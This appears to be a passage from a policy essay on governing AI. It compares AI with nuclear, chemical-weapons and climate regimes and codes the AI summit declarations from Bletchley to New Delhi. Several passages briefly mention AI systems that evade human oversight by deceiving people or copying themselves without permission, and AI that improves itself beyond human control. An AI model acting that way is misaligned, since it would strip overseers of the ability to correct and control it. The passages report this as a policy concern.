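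The signatories had different things at stake. Hinton and Bengio lent their scientific reputations to a claim that many colleagues disputed. Altman and Hassabis warned about their own companies' products, which invited regulation but also advertised how powerful those products might become. Elon Musk, speaking for himself, went further than the statement's balanced wording and called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

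By the end of May, speakers had used nuclear war to rank the danger of AI, reactor licences as a model for national law, and the IAEA as a model for an international agency. Klyman and Piliero mention that Jason Matheny, a former White House official, drew a smaller lesson from permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the idea of these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Matheny wanted an equivalent for AI, a safety technology "that you would want your competitors to use". Rivals could adopt such a device without creating an agency or trusting each other very much.

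### Guterres and an agency for AI

On 12 June, three weeks after OpenAI's post, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) described him as backing a proposal by AI executives.

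Guterres treated the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, though he worded the idea cautiously. A secretary-general cannot create such an agency, because governments have to agree on its powers and pay for it. An agency would have given the United Nations a central place in AI policy while the G7 and other groups of richer countries were holding their own talks. However, he risked having governments see the plan as the companies' idea.

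Guterres could appoint advisers on his own authority. He announced a high-level advisory body on AI in June and launched it in October. At the launch, recorded in the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he described watching an AI-generated video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he doesn't speak. The body could study options for governing AI but had no power to inspect anyone.

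### Sunak and the proposals before Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also supported global regulation of AI safety in June 2023, according to SBS's *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog*. Britain announced that month that it would host a summit. Some critics said the world already had enough meetings on AI. Britain responded by focusing on frontier AI, which other forums had largely left aside, and by inviting countries that those forums excluded. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria among those countries.

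Sunak made his fullest case in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit. He repeated the extinction statement, with its reference to pandemics and nuclear war. But his proposal for an international panel of experts was inspired by a climate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. He also announced a British AI safety institute to test models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

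Sunak thus ranked AI with dangers that governments handle through inspections and emergency powers, but he proposed an institution that would write reports. This made diplomatic sense because a scientific panel does not require any government to open its laboratories, so the United States and China could both attend a summit that discussed one. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) noted that critics find the IPCC slow and that its findings are not binding, but said a similar body could still help governments that knew little about AI.

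Britain stood to gain influence. Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote that it wanted to "cement itself as a credible leader in AI globally" and would have to rely at first on "convening power and example-setting". A modest agreement at a summit would help Britain do that, whereas demanding an inspectorate and failing to get one would have hurt its chances.

Some industry figures also preferred the climate panel as a model. In the *Financial Times* that October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had invested in AI companies, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They argued that governments needed an independent account of what AI could do before they could regulate it sensibly. Their panel would have reported on companies like these but had no power over them, though it might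 also have given governments better grounds for stricter rules later.

In an interview with *The Guardian* the same month, Hassabis proposed that governments begin with something like the IPCC, then create a CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit models. He also compared the danger with climate change and warned against repeating the world's slow response to it. Under his plan, Google DeepMind would have faced outside audits only at the last stage. The order is also reasonable, since inspectors need agreed tests and scientists had few in 2023.

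The speakers in October 2023 asked for less than OpenAI had in May, though they described the danger in similar terms. Chatham House also mentions the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks whether countries enforce common standards, as a model. Under this model, countries that met a minimum standard for AI might restrict trade with those that did not.

### How the comparisons changed by 2026

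Altman stopped supporting reactor-style licensing for AI. In 2023 he asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency and praised Welch's analogy, though he also warned that regulation could lose America its leadership in AI. By May 2025 that risk had become his reason for opposing prior approval. He told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful models. He was objecting to domestic approval, which left open the question of an international agency.

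Nuclear comparisons returned to the United Nations in September 2026, while AI companies themselves were increasingly calling for slower development. Guterres warned of AI's risks shortly after President Donald Trump had played them down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). In an interview on 16 September, a candidate to succeed Guterres went further and called for AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

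The candidate was Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian news report of the interview, reports that she said the world was close to a third world war and that AI would make it more dangerous than nuclear weapons alone. She thought humanity's most important tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and to regulate AI, and she wanted the United States and China to agree on AI's future.

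A-Baki ranked the danger and demanded regulation, but her comparison does not make clear how that regulation should work. The main treaty on nuclear weapons recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the bomb. Applying the same rule to frontier AI would reserve the technology for a few countries, which is hard to reconcile with her view that every country should have a voice.

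She was one of eight candidates, and a strong position on AI could help her stand out. She also described herself as a very good friend of Trump, who had just made light of the risk and whose government could veto any candidate. In August, Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) had listed Rafael Grossi among the candidates. As director general of the IAEA, he had direct experience of the nuclear precedent.

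The next day Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü argued in *Time* that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Üzümcü used to lead the organisation whose inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, so he could speak about international inspection from experience. Neither had an AI company's interests to protect. They used the older dangers mainly to show that control is possible (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). That is a fair reply to people who think global rules are hopeless, but these precedents have a mixed record. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without abolishing them, and international health rules did not prevent the Covid-19 pandemic.

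Some people still compared AI with older dangers only to rank it. An October 2026 Lancet study named the malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats that could cause human extinction this century, but rated the likelihood of both as low, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The study's claim is more specific than the 2023 statement, which covered extinction from AI by any route, including the loss of human control.

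Guterres had meanwhile changed his comparison. In 2023 he had taken the IAEA, which mainly checks governments, as a model for a new agency. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that the technologies people trust most, "aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and beyond", had earned that trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he then asked for the same standard for AI. He now used nuclear energy as one of several examples of industries that showed control was possible, and the duty he drew from them fell on companies.

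Guterres still wanted "credible and independent oversight", so the change doesn't prove that he had given up on an agency. But he could now point to a scientific panel on AI within the United Nations, which he said gave all countries the same evidence to work from. The panel is close to what Sunak, Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted to borrow from climate policy. Guterres also asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, beginning with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Most of that year will fall after his successor takes office on 1 January 2027.

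## What did the summit declarations borrow?

In 2023, politicians and company leaders named the IAEA, the American drug regulator and the UN climate panel as models for governing AI. The governments that met at the AI summits borrowed much less openly. No declaration from Bletchley to Paris names the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or any drug regulator. The ministers' statement from Seoul, which names the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, is the only summit text to name an older regime for dangerous technology. The texts also describe, without citing a source, hazards and procedures that resemble older ones, and they support a scientific body that resembles the climate panel.

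### Who signed

Britain invited a broad group to Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China but not Russia, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text agreed there. Only ten countries (the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. The next day, the EU and ministers from a wider group of 27 countries signed a longer statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to the consultancy Access Partnership. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand appear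 on it.

| Text | Date and host government | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023, Britain | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024, South Korea and Britain | 10 countries and the EU | China and India |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024, South Korea and Britain | 27 countries and the EU, including India | China and Brazil |
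| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024, South Korea and Britain | 16 companies at first, including one from China | Most Chinese developers |
| Paris statement | February 2025, France | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026, India | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, China and Russia | No leading AI power |

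Only two of the five government texts, those from Bletchley and New Delhi, have both American and Chinese signatures. The two otherwise have little in common, but neither names an older treaty or mentions thresholds for dangerous models. The ministers' statement from Seoul, which China did not sign, names two treaties and promises work on thresholds.

### Coding the texts

The coding looks for four kinds of borrowing:

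- **A precedent named outright.** The text names a treaty, agency or regime from another field. Earlier agreements about AI do not count, so the OECD's AI principles, which the leaders welcomed in Seoul, are left out.
- **A hazard taken from another regime.** The text names a danger that older rules already cover.
- **A procedure taken without its source.** The text asks for something that regulators in other fields already require, such as testing or incident reports, but does not mention those fields.
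- **An institution copied.** The text creates or supports a body that closely resembles an older one.

| Text | Precedent named | Hazard | Procedure | Institution | Sample phrase and its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None | Misuse of biotechnology, cyber attacks | Safety testing, categories of risk | None | "cybersecurity and biotechnology" (hazard) |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex | None | None | Monitoring of incidents | Shared scientific assessments | "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" (procedure) |
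| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Two weapons conventions and a Security Council resolution | Chemical and biological weapons | Plans for risk thresholds, outside evaluation | Shared scientific reports | "such as the Chemical Weapons Convention" (precedent) |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | None | None | Limits on risk, a duty to stop | None | "would be deemed intolerable" (procedure) |
| Paris statement | None | None | None | A UN scientific panel | "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" (institution) |
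| New Delhi Declaration | None | None | None | None | "industry-led voluntary measures" (no borrowing) |

At Bletchley, governments wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Both fields already had rules, including a treaty that bans biological weapons, but the declaration mentions none of them. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration does not mention nuclear war, pandemics or extinction, although Sunak had repeated those comparisons a week earlier. China, India and Saudi Arabia could therefore sign it without accepting that AI belonged in the same class as nuclear weapons.

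The annex to the Seoul Declaration lists steps that governments "may" take together, including monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. Aviation authorities and drug regulators have collected incident reports for decades, so this counts as a borrowed procedure in the coding. The same annex commends AI safety institutes. These don't count as an institution copied from another field, because governments were copying them from one another, beginning with Britain's and America's.

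Procedures are the hardest of the four to code because a drafter who wrote "safety testing" may not have had medicines or aircraft in mind. Software companies tested their products long before anyone proposed a regulator for AI. The procedure column therefore records only resemblance, and showing where each phrase came from would require drafting notes or interviews. Searching for single words can also mislead. "Safeguards" appears several times in the Seoul texts, but there it means protections in general, such as a filter that stops a model from answering a dangerous question, rather than the IAEA's inspections.

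There are several possible reasons the declarations don't mention older regimes. Naming the IAEA would have raised the question of inspections, which few governments were ready to discuss. A precedent also gives opponents something specific to attack, as Russia showed when it answered the blinding-laser comparison in the talks on autonomous weapons. A summit text also has to suit governments that see AI mainly as an opportunity. The first paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration is about AI's potential to improve human wellbeing, and the risks come later.

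Most of the Bletchley text consists of what Finnemore would call principles rather than norms. One passage comes closer to a norm, giving developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, "including through systems for safety testing". It specifies who should act and roughly what they should do, but not which tests they should run or what should happen if a model fails.

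### Chemical and biological weapons

The Seoul ministers were much more specific. They wrote that a model would pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, Security Council Resolution 1540 and human rights law.

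The two conventions ban these weapons and require member states to stop people on their territory from making them. Resolution 1540, from 2004, binds all UN members and covers terrorists and other non-state groups. It forbids governments to help such groups obtain "nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery", and requires governments to pass laws to stop the groups from obtaining them. The ministers' wording follows this closely, including the "means of delivery", but omits nuclear weapons. They didn't explain the omission. One possible reason is that the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which no AI model can supply, whereas advice might help a group more with a chemical or biological weapon.

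Landmine campaigners had argued by analogy, but the ministers treated AI as a new means of obtaining weapons that governments had already banned, so the old law applied without any need to liken AI to a chemical weapon. An opponent of this argument has to dispute the factual claim that a model gives a would-be attacker meaningful help, and cannot simply propose a more harmless comparison.

The argument also meets most of the conditions for a successful graft. People can easily imagine a poison gas attack, nearly every government respects the two conventions, and the legal duties already exist. The weak point is the object of the rule, "meaningfully assist", which needs a definition because textbooks and search engines assist people too.

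The ministers did not go on to argue that a government that must keep chemical weapons from terrorists must also control who can use a model capable of helping them. The statement only affirms the "continuing importance" of the law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". This qualification was useful because Israel, which signed the statement, has not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention or joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The paragraph therefore creates no new duties for governments or companies.

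The next paragraph of the statement concerns models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. No older regime covers a product that does this, and the ministers cited no law. They said that more data was needed and that developers should put protections in place. Loss of control was arguably the newer danger, but the ministers used firmer language about weapons because they could take it from existing agreements.

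### Risk thresholds and stopping development

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Companies had made a similar promise the day before. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' plan as a main result of the meeting and gave biological and chemical weapons as the leading example.

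The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the first 16 companies to sign. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government signed nothing in Seoul. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

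Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, explains how it chose these thresholds, and gives examples. It then monitors how close the model is to crossing one. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that its protections bring the remaining risk back below that threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the Paris summit, each company also had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do all this.

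British safety regulators have worked with a similar idea since 1988, when the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. Under that scheme, a plant may not operate if its risk exceeds an upper limit, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The British government helped arrange the AI commitments, so its officials may have carried the vocabulary over, but nothing in the text of the commitments confirms this.

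The two schemes differ in who sets the limit. The Health and Safety Executive proposed a limit for members of the public of a one in 10,000 risk of death a year. The AI commitments contain no number, and each company defines "intolerable" for itself and decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. Governments may contribute, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies would work out the thresholds with governments and others before the Paris meeting. The commitments themselves are weaker and provide only for "input from trusted actors".

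One sentence connects the company text to the ministers' statement by stating that the thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" that a company's home government has joined. For most of these companies, that would include the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, so a company could hardly call it tolerable for a model to help people make nerve gas. The weapons treaties therefore influence what companies should do, although the text does not name them.

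The company commitments come closer than any other summit text to Finnemore's definition of a norm. They name the actors, describe the conduct and specify what should happen when a company cannot meet the standard. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models in extreme cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The promise not to *develop* a model goes further than most product rules, which apply only when a company wants to sell what it has built. But the promise is voluntary, and a company that wants to continue can move its threshold if it publicly explains the change.

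### The climate-panel precedent

The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the climate panel (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists from many countries volunteer to assess published studies for the panel, which does no research of its own, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line. A full set of reports takes several years, but a government that has approved a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily dispute it in later negotiations.

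Just before Bletchley, Sunak had proposed a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The declaration instead supported "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". This was a looser arrangement, because members of a network can each do their own research without having to agree on a conclusion. Britain came closer to the IPCC model outside the declaration, in a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament announcing a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. The report would "collate and distil" existing knowledge about frontier AI's capabilities and risks.

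An interim version was ready by the Seoul summit, about six months later. Ministers there took note of it and resolved to work together on further reports. The full version appeared in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition followed in February 2026.

Bengio's report keeps the climate panel's main procedure, in which a large group of scientists assesses existing research with advice from many governments. It drops the governments' line-by-line approval, and the writers had the final say over the content. This suited a field in which a report can be out of date within months. It also prevented any one government from weakening the findings, although governments that never approved the text are freer to ignore it.

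The United Nations took up the idea separately, when its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI. The signatories in Paris repeated that commitment, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them for a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase very close to the IPCC's description of its own work. Unlike Bengio's report, the panel belongs to an organisation in which every country has a vote, and it covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

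The climate panel influenced the summits more clearly than any other precedent debated in 2023. It has reached the third step on the scale of traction, because people now have the job of writing similar reports on AI. It was also the least demanding precedent, since a government that dislikes a panel's findings can carry on as before. Governments copied the institution without grafting a norm, because a scientific assessment does not prescribe what anyone should do.

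Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn of a "hollowness risk" in new mechanisms such as the UN panel. The warning is reasonable, though the IPCC also took time to gain influence. Its first report appeared in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN climate convention, and they used its later reports to negotiate emission targets. The AI panels will gain similar influence only if governments start negotiating something that requires their findings.

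### France changes the agenda

France called its meeting the "AI Action Summit". The leaders in Seoul were already using this name in May 2024, so the change of emphasis began months before Donald Trump won back the presidency. France organised the summit around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, became part of the trust theme.

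The result was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which Digital Watch reproduces. Its priorities include wider access to AI, a market not dominated by a few companies, good jobs and lower energy use. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not add to them. The statement omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then and does not mention chemical or biological weapons. It mentions the International Energy Agency, which was to help track AI's use of electricity, but not the IAEA.

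The new agenda served French interests. France had a leading AI company in Mistral and wanted investment, and it announced commitments worth more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that he too favoured cutting red tape but that some regulation was necessary for trust, DW reported. France also had a reasonable argument for widening the subject. Most countries do not build frontier models, and AI's effect on jobs or the cost of using it may matter more to them than a test for dangerous capabilities.

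Supporters of the earlier summits were disappointed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that people working on AI safety had expected France to respect what was begun at Bletchley, even if France's priorities were different. It adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for different reasons. According to CSIS, the American government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral institutions and its references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's commentary describes this explanation as widespread speculation. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, so the United States is very unlikely to have objected to the lack of safety commitments.

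Vagueness may have been one reason Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. A spokesperson said that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports the same two reasons. The first complaint is close to Finnemore's point about vague principles. The second is harder to assess. A note at the head of the statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI", but the earlier summits took the same approach, and the Seoul summit still discussed terrorists with chemical weapons, which is a non-military question of national security.

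Another RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, suggests that Britain's refusal could show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. A less flattering explanation is that Britain did not want to side against Washington, and its conduct a year later lends this some support.

### New Delhi

Far more governments endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit than had endorsed any earlier text. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported 86 countries the day after its release. Late endorsements raised the number to 90 in the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), which also lists the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration, as did Russia, which had signed none of the earlier texts.

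This text contains none of the four kinds of borrowing. It does not mention frontier AI, thresholds, weapons, Bletchley or Seoul, or use the words "safety" and "risk". In the section on secure and trusted AI, the governments recognise the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures". In most of the other sections, they take note of voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a collection of successful uses that other countries might adopt.

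India's declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase that means "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and later cites another for the principle that "the world is one family". From these the governments drew the idea that every country should have affordable access to AI and share in its benefits. This fits Acharya's theory of localization well, because India kept the summit as a form of cooperation, pruned the parts about dangerous models, and attached the rest to its own traditions and to developing countries' older demand for a fair share of new technology. That demand is also an established norm, so the declaration still relies on adjacency, though not to any regime for controlling danger.

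Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". Britain's signature is hard to reconcile with its position in Paris, because the New Delhi text has no more practical clarity than the Paris one and does not mention national security. The difference was that the United States signed this time. Britain may also have decided that staying outside a text backed by 90 countries would reduce its influence and achieve nothing.

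The companies also narrowed their promises. In Seoul they had undertaken to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. In India they made new pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The first concerns evidence about how people use AI in practice. Such evidence is useful to a labour ministry, for example, but collecting it would not require a company to hold back a dangerous model. The new pledges did not cancel the Seoul commitments, which the governments' declaration did not mention.

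The widest agreement was thus also the least specific, as Finnemore's account would lead us to expect. But the number of signatories does not explain all the differences between the declarations. The Paris statement had more than twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration and still supported a UN scientific panel. In Seoul, the leaders' declaration had fewer signatories than the ministers' statement and also contained fewer borrowings. The host government's aims and the change of president in Washington probably mattered at least as much.

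### The Manchester Compact

Britain returned to the subject of safety on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that governments should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

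Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, which he said had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The proposal has four "guardrails", each with a precedent in the earlier texts.

| Proposed guardrail | Nearest earlier text |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in | The Seoul ministers' paragraph on models that evade human oversight |
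| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | The monitoring of incidents in the annex to the Seoul Declaration, and the companies' promise of transparency |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | The Seoul ministers' support for "credible external evaluations" |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Bletchley's concern about misuse, and the emphasis on benefits in every text |

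By the same coding, the proposal borrows two procedures, incident reporting and independent checks, again without giving a source. It names no precedent and copies no institution. It is firmer on both procedures than the governments were in Seoul, where they said only that they might monitor incidents and recognised only a role in promoting outside evaluation. "Bad actors" is too general to count as a hazard borrowed from another regime, and no older regime covers the danger that worries Burnham most, AI that builds its successors.

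Britain's announcement leaves out the two most specific parts of the Seoul texts: the thresholds and duty to stop developing a model, and the references to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Some of this may return in the details of new international standards, which Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is due to publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries.

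A duty to let independent experts check a model is only as useful as the checks. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments could agree on the human-control guardrail without knowing how a company would show that it had met it.

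So far the compact is only a proposal in a speech. Britain intends to seek an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This avoids setting British rules that other countries might not follow. It also means that Burnham will be asking other governments to accept duties that British law does not yet impose on developers.

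Choosing the G20 brings in the states that Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical. The United States and China are both members, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both. That has become harder to get because the two countries are moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The G20 also works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or weaken it in negotiations. The two AI summit texts that both have signed contain no duty to report incidents and no independent checks on developers.

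## Can nuclear controls work for AI?

In 2023, several politicians and company leaders wanted an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, but governments have not called for one in any summit declaration. The IAEA's safeguards, its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, depend on nuclear material that inspectors can count and on governments that will act when the count is wrong. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of nuclear material, and the governments best able to act are those of the United States and China, but the inspectors would be checking those countries' companies.

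### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American plan for nuclear control went much further than today's system. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear fuel and bombs, and nobody else could have done dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was still developing a bomb, rejected the plan.

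*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same suspicion could defeat an agreement on AI. If the United States proposed to stop development at today's level, China could object that the agreement would preserve American companies' lead.

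In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, under supervision. The IAEA opened in 1957 with two competing tasks, promoting nuclear energy and trying to ensure that nobody uses the technology for military purposes.

Meanwhile, nuclear weapons were spreading. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have them by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other, and neither wanted more nuclear powers. Their talks in Geneva led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, think that mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible, and doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they see a similar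 benefit in restraint.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy and receive help with it. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament, but the treaty does not oblige them to accept the same inspections. The five volunteered some of their commercial plants for inspection because other countries feared that safeguards would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

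Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often leave out what a government would gain by joining. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz describes as an explicit imitation of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, is an exception. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and limit non-members' access to essential inputs such as advanced chips.

### How safeguards work

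*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the five-step procedure the IAEA uses to check a country's declared nuclear facilities. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, and the paper appeared a month before Altman cited the IAEA to the Senate.

1. The government declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except for mines, mills and some waste sites, and supplies the floor plans.
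2. Each facility keeps an account of its material, and the government reports the figures to the agency. The list gives the type, amount, form and location of everything in stock.
3. Inspectors check the account. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also put seals and cameras on stored material, so that they do not have to measure it again on every visit.
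4. If the figures do not match, the agency asks the government to explain. It can repeat the measurements or request access to other places.
5. If it still cannot confirm that the government is complying, it can report the case to the United Nations Security Council. It does not need proof of a weapons programme. The Council's members then decide what to do, since the NPT sets no penalties.

The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", its estimate of the amount needed for one bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kg, though critics argue that a competent designer would need only 1 to 4 kg. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

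This system has worked well at the places it covers. According to Baker, no government has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq nearly succeeded, working partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and other countries learned of the programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the safeguards missed. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the agency's record "extraordinarily successful" with the exception of Iraq. That is too generous, although no country has acquired the bomb while it belonged to the treaty, since North Korea announced its withdrawal first.

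The original agreements were not designed to find hidden sites. Some negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find them, and many governments would not accept inspectors with wider powers. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and take samples. A cloth wiped over a surface can pick up uranium particles that a government has tried to conceal. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have accepted the protocol, but the agency still relies heavily on tips from intelligence services to know where to look.

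### Inspection without enforcement

The IAEA cannot punish countries. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) illustrates this with Iran. After whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, the agency inspected the sites and reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and then a deal in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The United States severely weakened the deal by leaving it in 2018.

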